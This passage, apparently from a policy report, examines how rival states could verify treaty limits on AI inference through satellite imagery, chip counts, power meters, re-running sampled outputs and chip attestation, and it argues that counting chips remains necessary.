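| VNET, Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | 221 MW | 123,000 | About 1,800 |
| Huawei, Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 MW | 81,000 | About 2,100 |

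If the Horinger site had the same mix of chips as Omaha, its 170 MW would support about 143,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000, but its cooling towers would look the same. Who owns or uses the chips can also be uncertain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, only as the possible owner and user of the chips there, and Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* marks Google DeepMind as a speculative user.

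### Following one Chinese site

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how much an outsider can learn about a site in China. Builders began clearing land for three zones there in October 2023, and only two of the zones later got enough cooling for AI.

The first building was running by June 2025, judging by its completed structure and the colored smears its cooling fans left in the satellite image. Many satellites photograph each color a fraction of a second apart, so a moving fan blade appears in a slightly different place in each color. The following March, analysts saw water vapor above that building's towers. They saw none above a second building, where a crane was still at work, and concluded that it wasn't yet running at full capacity. By May, the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

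The analysts needed other people's information about the chips. Another building under construction, which they expect to open in early 2028, can reportedly hold 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. They assume it will contain only about 76,000, because the racks in the surrounding development zone are reportedly 76 percent full. They also relied partly on a local government announcement for one building's opening date.

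A government that wanted to hide its capacity could stop publishing these details. The analysts could still see the fans and the vapor, but they would know much less about what was inside.

### Heat, electricity and paperwork

Thermal infrared cameras measure heat directly. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest looking for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day because their chips never stop running. Wasil and colleagues think the heat is difficult to mask. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can make thermal images with pixels as small as 3.5 meters, and the Federation of American Scientists expects such images to show useful details of data centers. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones, but a rival state can bar drones from its airspace.

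Electricity records could reveal a site that images miss, since a data center draws a lot of power at a steady rate. Wasil and colleagues note that a foreign government would probably have to steal the records. It would also find many false matches. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories have similarly flat demand, and officials have identified 137 crypto mines in the United States alone.

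Permits are much more useful for watching America than for watching China. Many American local governments post them online, where Chinese analysts can find the number of generators, the owner's name and sometimes blueprints. Few American analysts could count on the same detail about a site in Inner Mongolia.

Purchasing records can show which chips someone bought, which cameras can't. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* drew on thousands of procurement documents that the Chinese military had published over three years, and concluded that the military was acquiring advanced American chips. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) traces chips to Chinese users through contracts, including one for a facial recognition server at Minzu University. But a contract doesn't necessarily show where the chips ended up, and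 a state that planned to cheat probably wouldn't advertise for bids.

Purchases other than chips could also reveal a site. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) proposes monitoring who buys the equipment needed to build and run data centers. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) add that the suppliers' public statements and private documents could point to hidden sites.

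### How much this helps with each limit

Outside observation can establish that a large site exists, whether it is running, and roughly how much power it can draw. How much that helps depends on the limit:

| Limit | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Pause on construction | Quite reliable for large new sites, but not for chips that go into existing buildings |
| Cap on a site's power | Large violations, but not small ones |
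| Annual energy cap | Very little, because images show equipment and whether it is running but not how hard it works over a year |
| Chip holdings cap | A rough total for known sites, if the guesses about chip types are right |
| Cap on concurrent agents | At most, how many agents the site could run |
| Customer quotas | Nothing, because images don't show whose requests a site answers |
| Agent IDs | Nothing from images, though foreign websites could count the IDs that agents show them |
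| Use-based licenses | Almost nothing, except through leaks or published contracts |

If a treaty capped the Horinger site at 200 MW of IT power, its estimated 170 MW would be within the cap. But the estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way, so the real figure could be from about 121 to 238 MW. An inspector could be fairly confident that the site didn't have 400 MW, but not that it had stayed below 200 MW.

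The number of agents is much harder to estimate. At the rates worked out earlier for Kimi K3, Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents could run about 74,000 to 135,000 agents if Huawei's chips handled the model as well as Nvidia's do. If Huawei used the whole site for training, it would run no agents, but the cooling fans would still be on, so an outside observer couldn't use them to tell the two cases apart.

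Outsiders often learn what a site is for because somebody tells them. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the plan, reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia and use them for inference. DeepSeek could decide to use the chips for something else after they arrived, without altering the building.

### How large could a hidden site be?

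Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty described earlier, thought intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. *How to Catch a GPU* reaches a similar figure by asking what cooling a site of each size would need:

| H100-equivalents | Power | What it would look like | How unusual that is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A fairly small building with large cooling towers or a big chiller plant | Very, since only 3 percent of small and medium-sized American commercial buildings have a cooling tower |
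| 1,000 | 1 MW | A building with air-cooled chillers | Not very, since hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | Not at all |

The 10 MW figure comes mainly from a test of an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that one analysis can't establish the size of the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

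No one was trying to hide the test sites. If a state did conceal a site, the same analysis could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although it describes 100,000 as difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could run roughly 90,000 to 170,000 agents at the rates above.

Like a power cap, this limit on detection loosens as chips improve. If performance per watt grows 30 percent a year, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 37,000 in five years and look the same from above.

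Sales records give a separate estimate of how many chips could be missing. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Another 1.1 million were in China, with no named owner. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million. That would be a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, since nobody is likely to have all of them in one place.

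The AI Futures Project has estimated how much China could hide from the United States under "Plan A", its proposal for a verified deal between the two countries. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that investigators could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, partly because giant data centers are hard to hide and partly because Nvidia, TSMC and others have customer records.

A more detailed estimate, quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal and that the United States competently carries out the plan's safeguards. China could then hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate of the hidden stock was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later discovery.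 The group behind the estimate says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains quite uncertain.

This figure is far above 100,000 because it covers a whole country's hidden chips, at a time when the world would have many more chips. At the New Carlisle data center's rate of 1,600 watts each, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would need 2.4 gigawatts, more than twice New Carlisle's power. China would almost certainly have to spread them out. If it put 10,000 at each site, it would need 150 sites, and one defector or careless supplier could expose any of them.

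China faces a different risk. American permits are easier to read than Chinese ones, and Epoch AI found that five American companies held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so China would know where to look first. But if the United States has ten times as much computing power as China and hides 1 percent of it, the hidden share would equal 10 percent of China's total.

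### The hardest places to search

A state could spread its inference over many small sites, like the 313 clusters of 16 chips in the earlier Kimi K3 example. Satellites could not identify these sites, so a foreign government would have to trace the chips before they arrived there.

Underground sites are harder to photograph, but Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction, which could make secret data centers harder to build. An underground data center also has to release its heat, so an infrared camera might find the vents. A data center could also be hidden on a military base, where outsiders expect guards, generators and a large power supply, and where its heat can mix with that of other buildings.

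Generating power on site keeps a data center out of the grid operator's records but can make it easier to see. xAI's Colossus data center had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in 2024. An aerial photograph in 2025 showed 35, and xAI began removing the extra ones after complaints. The turbines' exhaust stacks look like rows of circles in satellite images. A state could avoid this by putting the power plant some distance away, though it would then need a power line.

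The hardest case is probably an ordinary data center that also holds AI chips. China had 633 large and very large data centers in 2023, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025). Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. Cooling equipment sometimes helps tell them apart, as it did at Horinger, but Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power per rack.

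If China put 1,000 H100-equivalents in each of its 633 sites, it would have 633,000 in total. Each site would need about 1.6 MW to run them. The owners could free up that power by removing other servers, so there would be no new cooling equipment for a satellite to detect.

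## What could inspectors check inside a data center?

A data center that trains models looks the same from outside as one that serves customers. To tell them apart, a rival state would need people or instruments inside the building, which the host would have to allow. The fullest account of what they could do there is *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four co-authors, most of them at the research organization RAND.

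In their framework, each state declares which AI chips it has and what they did. Inspectors then have to establish four things:

- The declared work really happened, so the model named in the log did write the answers listed there.
- That work obeyed the rules.
- The chips in known data centers did nothing else.
- There are no hidden data centers.

A state that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to notice, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. The framework covers work that takes thousands of chips several months. Much smaller violations could fall within the measurement error and go undetected.

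### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle address all four points:

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | The chip keeps a signed record of what it ran | Unsolved problems, and states may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy some of the data passing between chips or servers | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
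| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments measure the chips from outside | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations to inspectors in private | Ready to use, effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple and with precedents, effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | In use already, effectiveness unclear |

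Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research advances a lot. Inspectors could use whistleblowers and interviews much sooner. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, and any of them might talk. To protect those who do, the company would regularly send employees to private meetings of equal length with inspectors, so that it couldn't tell who had reported something.

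Relying on whistleblowers probably works better for limits on training than for limits on use. Training a frontier model secretly takes a large team, while a few engineers could let a server exceed its token limit. There will also be fewer potential whistleblowers as AI takes over more of the engineering.

A network tap could not store all the traffic it would need to monitor. Traffic between individual chips runs to terabytes per second, through proprietary connections that are very hard to tap. Traffic between servers is around 100 gigabytes per second, which would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. A tap would have to keep a random sample, and nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such a sample that a cluster ran only the declared program.

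### Re-running a sample of answers

If a site declares that an approved model wrote a certain answer, inspectors can run the same model on the same prompt, using chips they trust, and compare the result with the declared answer. This takes less computation than writing the answer did. The site had to produce one token at a time, but the inspectors already have the full text, so they can run the model over all of it in one pass and see which token it would have chosen at each point. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the throughput of this kind of processing at three to five times that of normal writing.

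An honest site's answer may not match exactly, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of addition can affect the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which it adds numbers, which can slightly change the result. When two possible tokens are almost tied, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which Qwen3-235B received the same prompt 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and produced 80 different answers.

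One solution is to remove the variation. Baker and colleagues list six causes, including random choices, rounding and rare hardware errors, and think engineers can eliminate each with fairly simple methods. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang have already adopted deterministic inference. *CoRun* (2026) uses padding to keep the computation the same shape however many requests arrive. On three models, all 32 test prompts produced exactly the same tokens and probabilities whether they ran alone or in a group of 32, though the answers were at most eight tokens long.

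Exact matching is easiest when both sides use the same chips and software. If the site uses Huawei chips and the inspectors trust only Nvidia's, they may have to tolerate small differences. Karvonen and colleagues do this by fixing the seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. With the same seed, more than 98 percent of tokens match. For the others, the inspectors calculate:

gap = score of the token they would have picked − score of the token the site reported

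Both scores come from the inspectors' own run. If they are 8.31 and 8.30, rounding probably explains the difference. Frequent gaps of 2 or 3 suggest the site ran something else.

The method almost perfectly distinguished a model from a version compressed to four bits per parameter, using only 300 tokens of output. That matters for a limit on use because an operator could declare the full model, run the compressed one and secretly use the spare computing power. The method worked less well across different chips. With one model on a mixture of A100s and H200s, a small change in how randomly the model chose its words was hard to detect.

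A correct answer also doesn't prove that the site did the work when it said it did. An operator could resubmit last month's answers to account for chips that were doing something else. Inspectors could look for duplicates, or make the answers depend on a new random number they supply every hour, so that nobody could prepare the answers in advance. It would be harder to catch an operator who padded the declared program with calculations that the chips never carry out.

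### How many checks are enough

Inspectors don't need to re-run everything. Suppose a site lists what each chip did in every hour of a month, and 1 percent of the entries are false. If inspectors recheck 300 entries chosen at random, the chance that all 300 are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

The size of the site hardly matters. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days, and 300 checks are still enough. The share of false entries matters much more:

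| False entries | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | About 30,000 |

At the site with 100,000 chips, 0.1 percent is 72,000 chip-hours, or 100 chips working secretly all month.

The calculation assumes that every recheck gives a definite answer. If a recheck exposes a false entry only half the time, the 95 percent falls to 78 percent. Rechecks can also raise false alarms. If 1 percent of honest entries fail, inspectors should expect about three failures at an honest site and about six at the cheating site, but they could easily get four or five at either.

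It also assumes that the list includes every chip-hour. If an operator leaves its secret work off, inspectors could recheck every entry and find nothing wrong, so an operator who understands this will omit the work rather than lie about it.

### Looking for work that isn't on the list

To find missing work, inspectors can ask whether the declared work explains how long the chips were busy:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

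Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Suppose a site keeps 10,000 H100s busy for a day, or 240,000 chip-hours. It declares that a model using 100 billion parameters per token read and generated 1.5 trillion tokens in total. That workload takes about 3 × 10²³ operations.

| Assumed utilization | Chip-hours explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 208,000 | 13 percent |
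| 50 percent | 167,000 | 31 percent |

If a data center's declared work accounts for only two thirds of what its chips could do, the operator might be hiding other work or might just be using the chips inefficiently. Baker and colleagues note that utilization ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work and the hardware. They suggest that inspectors could help honest operators become more efficient, which would shrink the unexplained gap.

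Every operation uses energy, but a power meter can still miss secret work because the energy per operation varies with the numbers being multiplied, their precision and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose the declared work could legitimately take between 80 and 120 units of energy. An operator who does it with 80 can use another 40 for secret work, and the meter will show a total of 120, which is still within that range. If the secret work uses as little energy per operation, it can include half as many operations as the declared work.

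In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much work an operator could hide from a power meter on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a less precise format that runs faster. This worst case may not be achievable in practice, but an actual schedule designed to match the expected energy hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. The limit falls to 0.059 times if inspectors can re-run the declared work at the same chip settings and the operator accepts further restrictions. Power readings alone are therefore weak evidence of how much a site computed, but re-running the declared work makes them much more useful.

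### Telling training from inference

Power readings are more useful for finding out what kind of work the chips are doing. This matters for the draft treaty described earlier, since Scher and colleagues would start monitoring chips by checking whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones.

To distinguish training from inference, inspectors could check whether the weights in memory change, since only training changes them. Numerical precision is a less reliable clue because developers sometimes train at low precision too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a check based on weight changes a medium chance of being feasible within three years.

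Training a large model also makes power use rise and fall in a regular pattern. About once a second, thousands of chips calculate together at high power, then exchange results at lower power. Inference has no such pattern, because requests come and go all the time. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a whole facility's supply. With only two readings per second, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1 percent of the time.

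They then tried eight ways to hide the rhythm, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step evaded the detector. This hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detector caught at least 87 percent of these runs. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model this way also took 93 to 267 percent more computation. The results are encouraging, but the power data came from a model of a data center, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could set off the detector.

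Inspectors could instead use a sensor on each chip to record its supply current during declared work, then flag any activity that doesn't match. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one Nvidia H200 running a small model. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, although it was built without any examples of training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

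If 100,000 chips each produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would get about 11,000 an hour. The real rate could be quite different, because the chip was busy for only half an hour of the 8.8 hours. A large site would probably need a rule that ignores isolated alarms, and operators could then try to trigger few enough alarms to be ignored.

The first recordings are also a weak point. Kimpson found that including about 90 seconds of training in the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold stopped the monitor from detecting the best-hidden kind of training. The monitor still detected ordinary training nearly every time, so a simple test wouldn't have revealed the problem. Inspectors would have to make sure that the operator couldn't train anything during the recordings.

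Neither detector checked for extra inference hidden among declared inference, which is how an operator would break a cap on use. Hidden inference would be much harder to spot because it could look exactly like the declared work. Detecting training is also less useful to inspectors than it once was, because a lab can use inference to generate the data for its next model, and the power readings would correctly show only inference.

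An agreement could make training harder. Baker and colleagues mention locking chips into small fixed groups that can serve customers but are impractical for training a large model. This wouldn't limit how many customers the chips serve.

### Signed records from the chip

Attestation would get the evidence from the chip itself:

1. The chip's maker builds in a secret key that the owner can't read.
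2. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software is an approved version. This is called secure boot.
3. The software records which model the chip loads and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight does.
4. The chip signs a certificate that links the model's hash to the input and output.
5. Inspectors check the signature and compare the hash with a list of approved models.

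Attestation is usually used with confidential computing, which hides data even from the chip's owner. Confidential computing typically slows language models on an H100 by less than 10 percent, so the slowdown isn't the main obstacle.

Trust is a bigger problem. China would have to believe that Nvidia hadn't left a back door for Washington, and the United States would have to believe the same about Huawei and Beijing. Security features of this kind have a poor record even without deliberate back doors. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 alone in Intel's and AMD's versions. Engineers often can't repair such flaws after the chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

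Certificates also don't reveal work that has no certificate. The chip would need to count the certificates it issued and store the count in memory that the owner couldn't alter, so that inspectors could notice if any were missing.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, inspectors would not need to trust the chip. It is a mathematical proof that a particular calculation gave a particular result, and anyone can check it without seeing the secret inputs. A company could prove that its approved model produced an answer while keeping the model's weights private.

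Proofs take far too long to generate for ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. An answer of 2,000 tokens normally needs about one pass per token, so the proof would take more than 18 days. At 50 tokens per second, the model would write the answer itself in 40 seconds, about 40,000 times as fast. Another system needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with only 7 billion parameters.

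Proving a few randomly chosen tokens would take less computation than proving all of them. But even if proofs took no computation or time, they would cover only the work that the operator chose to declare. The operator could use the same chips for undeclared work a minute later, and the proofs would not reveal it.

### Four claims a state might make

Suppose a state promises that one of its data centers obeys a limit on use. What inspectors would need depends on the promise:

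| Claim | What the site would log | What inspectors would sample or re-run | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| This site served at most so many tokens | Model, token count and hash for each request, plus power and chip-hours | Random requests, to confirm the model and the count | Requests left out of the log |
| These chips did only inference | Power or current, several times a second or faster | Recordings of declared work, to compare with the readings | Inference that produces training data |
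| Only approved models ran | The hash of every model that the chips loaded | Random answers, using the approved weights | Another model whose answers never enter the log |
| No more than so many agents ran | Which agent made each request, and when it started and stopped | Random sessions, to confirm the text | Several agents logged as one |

It is fairly easy to show that a particular model wrote a particular answer. But all four claims are about what didn't happen, so even a perfect log of declared work is never enough to verify them.

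The claim that a data center runs only inference is probably the easiest to check, because large training runs leave a pattern that is hard to hide. But the claim is less useful than it sounds, for the reason given above.

The token limit depends on how precisely inspectors can account for the site's total work. If a site could serve a trillion tokens a day, the best result from the A100 tests, 0.059, would allow about 59 billion hidden tokens a day. A hidden model with a tenth as many parameters could produce about 590 billion tokens with the same number of operations. Inspectors could therefore be much more confident about a limit on computation than one on tokens.

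Checking that only approved models ran raises the same problem of missing work. It is also difficult in practice because a cloud site may run thousands of customized models for its customers. Every customized version would have to be on the approved list, and inspectors would need access to its weights whenever they wanted to re-run an answer. Attestation would help most here, if the chips were secure, because they could block any model that wasn't on the list from loading.

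The number of agents is the hardest thing to check. If a server is handling 10,000 requests, they could come from 10,000 agents, from 500 agents with 20 helpers each, or from people asking about recipes. The chips do the same calculations in each case. Re-running a request confirms the text but not which agent sent it, and the program that turns a model into an agent may run on a customer's laptop in another country. Agent IDs wouldn't solve this, since many agents can share one. Inspectors could more realistically check the number of requests in progress at once, and a treaty would do better to limit that.

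### Checking without giving away secrets

To re-run an answer, inspectors need the prompt and the model's weights. The prompt may contain medical records or military plans, and the weights may be the company's most valuable property. Baker and colleagues suggest using a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. A check could work like this:

1. For each request, the site stores the prompt and answer, and gives inspectors only a hash. They can't read the text from the hash, but they can later confirm that the site hasn't changed it.
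2. The inspectors choose some hashes at random.
3. The host loads the matching prompts and answers into the cluster, together with the weights.
4. The inspectors supply and guard the chips, so they can trust the result. The host controls everything and everyone leaving the room, and may have to block radio signals.
5. The cluster re-runs the answers and reports only whether each one passed.

If each check gives only a yes or a no, 300 checks reveal less than 40 bytes. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 1.4 terabytes, so nobody could steal them this way. If a check fails, however, the inspectors will want to know why, and the details will reveal more than a yes or a no. To limit this, they could first ask for an explanation, then check the suspicious part of the site more closely, and ask to see the code only if neither step explained the failure.

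Storing the prompts may be more controversial than re-running them, because some AI companies promise certain customers not to keep any. The site could delete the prompts after a few days, or large customers could keep their own records and produce them on request. A defense ministry would probably insist on keeping its own, but it would still have to let chips supplied by a rival read some of its prompts. Baker and colleagues also consider exempting customers who use very little. Inspectors would then have to check that no large customer was posing as many small ones. Storage would add only about 0.01 percent to the cost of inference.

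A power meter doesn't record anyone's prompts, but the host may worry that it contains a hidden transmitter. Both sides could agree on a simple design and take apart a random sample of the meters. Inspectors could then read the meters on site while the host watches, as nuclear inspectors do.

Parts of this already exist. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to test a model with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Anthropic had no reason to sabotage that test, but checks under a treaty would have to withstand sabotage by a government that controlled the building, the staff and perhaps the chip factory.

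Much of the rest remains to be built. States would need trusted clusters, tamper-proof server cases, and possibly millions of sensors, one per chip. They would also need better estimates of how much time and power honest work takes, and expert teams to try to cheat the system before anyone relies on it. In early 2025, Baker and colleagues found that most of these problems were getting little or no research. They mention $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of devices that would monitor chips from outside, about the price of 137 H100s.

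## Does any of these limits replace counting chips?

In an agreement between rivals, each side mainly wants to know what the other government is doing. Ansari's September 2026 ratings of twenty ways to govern inference suggest that most available tools help very little with that.

### How Ansari rated the tools

Ansari started with 27 candidate tools, dropped or merged seven, and checked the remaining 20 against what Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offered in May 2026. Six of the 20 monitor use, for example by counting tokens. Seven verify claims about use, for example with signed records, and seven enforce rules, for example with rate limits.

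Fifteen of the twenty limits rely on technology that is in commercial use. Two more could be ready within about three years, two need five to ten years of research, and one, metering the energy used by each request, is speculative. The standard for "ready" is low. For example, providers count tokens to bill their customers, but a foreign inspector can't easily check the count.

Ansari also rated how well each of the twenty tools works against different adversaries. Thirteen are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a more capable user, and three against a state that uses someone else's service. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself; three are partly effective and seventeen are inadequate.

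Most of the tools work on a provider's servers, so a state with its own data center can avoid them. The partial exceptions are attestation by secure chips, signatures on an agent's actions, and rate limits. Attestation and signatures depend on secret keys that are hard to forge, although a state might steal them. Ansari gives rate limits partial credit because even a state that hosts its own models would need commercial platforms to reach commercial scale.

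These limits don't seem to replace counting chips, even partly, if the aim is to limit a state's total use of AI. A state with a million chips may not need anyone else's platform. A signature can prove that Claude took a particular action, but a state running a downloaded model can leave its agents' actions unsigned.

The ratings are mostly one person's judgment. An engineer who hadn't seen Ansari's scores rated seven of the twenty tools for readiness, agreed exactly on five, and was one step stricter on the other two. The agreement score is 0.74, where 1 is perfect, or 0.53 if small and large disagreements count equally. With only seven tools, changing one rating would move the first score by about 0.13. Nobody re-rated the tools' strength against adversaries, which matters most here. Still, the result for states probably doesn't depend much on the rater, because it follows from where the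 tools operate.

### When controls on inference can stand in for controls on hardware

Ansari had rated twenty hardware controls in an earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and later compared the inference controls with them. Nine inference controls do roughly the same job as a hardware control. A model provider's token records, for example, resemble a cloud company's records of chip-hours. Three others depend on hardware controls. For example, a rule that a company must process requests inside one country works only if someone knows where the chips are. The remaining eight have no close equivalent.

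For the nine matching controls, Ansari proposes a "conditional substitution principle". A regulator gets similar coverage from controlling training or controlling inference if two conditions hold:

- Most of the activity that the regulator cares about happens at the stage it controls.
- Developers have only a limited ability to replace training with inference, or inference with training.

Ord's exchange rate suggests that the second condition is weak when a regulator controls only training. The swap also works in reverse, because a developer facing controls only on inference can train the model further until it reaches the same answers quickly. Ansari thinks frontier developers already replace training with inference. This substitution makes hardware controls more important, because training and inference both need chips.

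The principle is about which stage to regulate. It doesn't address secret chips. Even if both conditions held, a state could use such chips to break a limit on inference in a building inspectors don't know about.

### Why a limit on use needs a chip count

Suppose two rival states each agree to generate at most 10 trillion output tokens a day, and inspectors can measure every declared data center perfectly. Every 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents would still add about 58 billion tokens a day, at the speeds SemiAnalysis measured for the open model Kimi K3 on B200 chips.

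| Hidden H100-equivalents | Extra tokens per day | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 58 billion | 0.6 percent |
| 100,000 | 580 billion | 6 percent |
| 1.5 million | 8.7 trillion | 87 percent |

The last row uses an estimate of how many chips China might be able to hide, made for the Plan A proposal. A state with that many secret chips could reach nearly twice its permitted use while passing every inspection. To rule this out, inspectors need to know roughly how many chips the state has and where they are.

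*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a narrower rule, a ban on using AI for certain kinds of AI research. Inspectors would run classifiers over prompts and answers to look for forbidden work. Because inference needs relatively few chips, they could be highly confident of compliance only if they monitored nearly all the relevant clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* applies the same reasoning to AI agreements in general, arguing that any hardware capable of a violation has to be under control, or inspectors will see only what each state decides to declare.

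A chip cap needs fewer kinds of checks than a limit on use. In an appendix to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues work out which of their four checks different promises require:

| Promise | Did the declared work happen? | Did it obey the rules? | Did known chips do anything else? | Are there hidden chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We own at most a million chips" | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
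| "We run at most 10 trillion tokens a day" | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| "We run the model we say we run" | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

The token limit applies their general approach. They add that for a rule about deployment alone, inspectors could skip the details of other work once they had confirmed how much computing power it used. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden chips.

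The count doesn't have to be perfect, and how many missing chips inspectors can accept depends on the purpose of the limit. A rival's 10,000 hidden chips hardly matter if a government fears that AI agents will replace half its workforce, but they may matter a great deal if it fears a cyberattack.

In principle, counting chips can also work without a cap. A state could own ten million chips and use only a million for AI, as long as inspectors knew where the others were and what they were doing. But the measurement error grows with the number of chips running. In the best case in the A100 tests, an operator could hide work equal to 5.9 percent of its capacity. If the state ran weather forecasts on the other nine million chips, the hidden work could equal that of 590,000 chips, more than half of what the limit allowed. Inspectors would probably insist that the state switch off most of the surplus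 chips and let inspectors seal them. The state would still own those chips but would get little benefit from them.

Counting chips also has an advantage over counting buildings. An operator can spread inference over hundreds of small sites without losing much speed, but a registered chip stays on the register wherever it is moved. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a way for chips to prove roughly where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Light can make a 3,000-kilometer round trip in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 1,500 kilometers away. If many chips stopped replying, the authorities would know something was wrong. To avoid the register altogether, a state would have to smuggle or make chips on a large scale.

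### Cases where a count may be unnecessary

A power cap looks like the best way to avoid counting chips. If two states agree that a particular site will draw no more than 100 megawatts, inspectors can check compliance with a meter, whatever chips are inside. A national cap is harder to verify because inspectors need a list of all the sites. They would have to inventory buildings instead of chips, and would miss AI chips hidden among ordinary servers.

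Tracking electricity also works less well than counting chips. Baker and colleagues note that electricity has many more uses, and that inspectors may struggle to trace a power plant's output to every building it supplies. A power meter alone can't distinguish AI from other heavy computing, such as climate simulations. Even a complete list of AI data centers would leave their computing power uncertain, because newer chips do more with each watt. A power cap can therefore replace a chip count only when a rough limit on large sites is enough.

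Renting is a more promising exception. If a country gets all its AI computing from American cloud companies, Washington can limit its use through those companies without sending inspectors. The American rule of November 2026 partly works this way for Chinese customers. But the cloud companies can't see chips the country owns or rents elsewhere, so renting works best for countries with very few chips of their own to count. It also works in only one direction, because the renting country can't see how the cloud companies use the rest of their chips.

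Two rivals could try to make renting mutual by putting their largest data centers in a neutral country and letting both sides inspect them, but each would still worry about the chips the other had kept at home.

A limit on private users that governments enforce together is the clearest exception. If the United States and China both wanted to stop criminals from running thousands of agents, each could order its own providers to check customers and share the names of offenders. Neither would need to know how many chips the other's army had. The international rules against money laundering work like this. More than 200 jurisdictions take part, and governments evaluate one another's enforcement. Ansari thinks these rules are a closer model for governing inference than arms control is.

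Such an agreement would still miss people who run models on their own hardware, so each government would need some idea of who in its territory owned large clusters, which it could get from sales records and power bills. If a company broke the rules, the other side might suspect that the company's government had helped. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory, because a government that fails to report one it should have noticed looks complicit.

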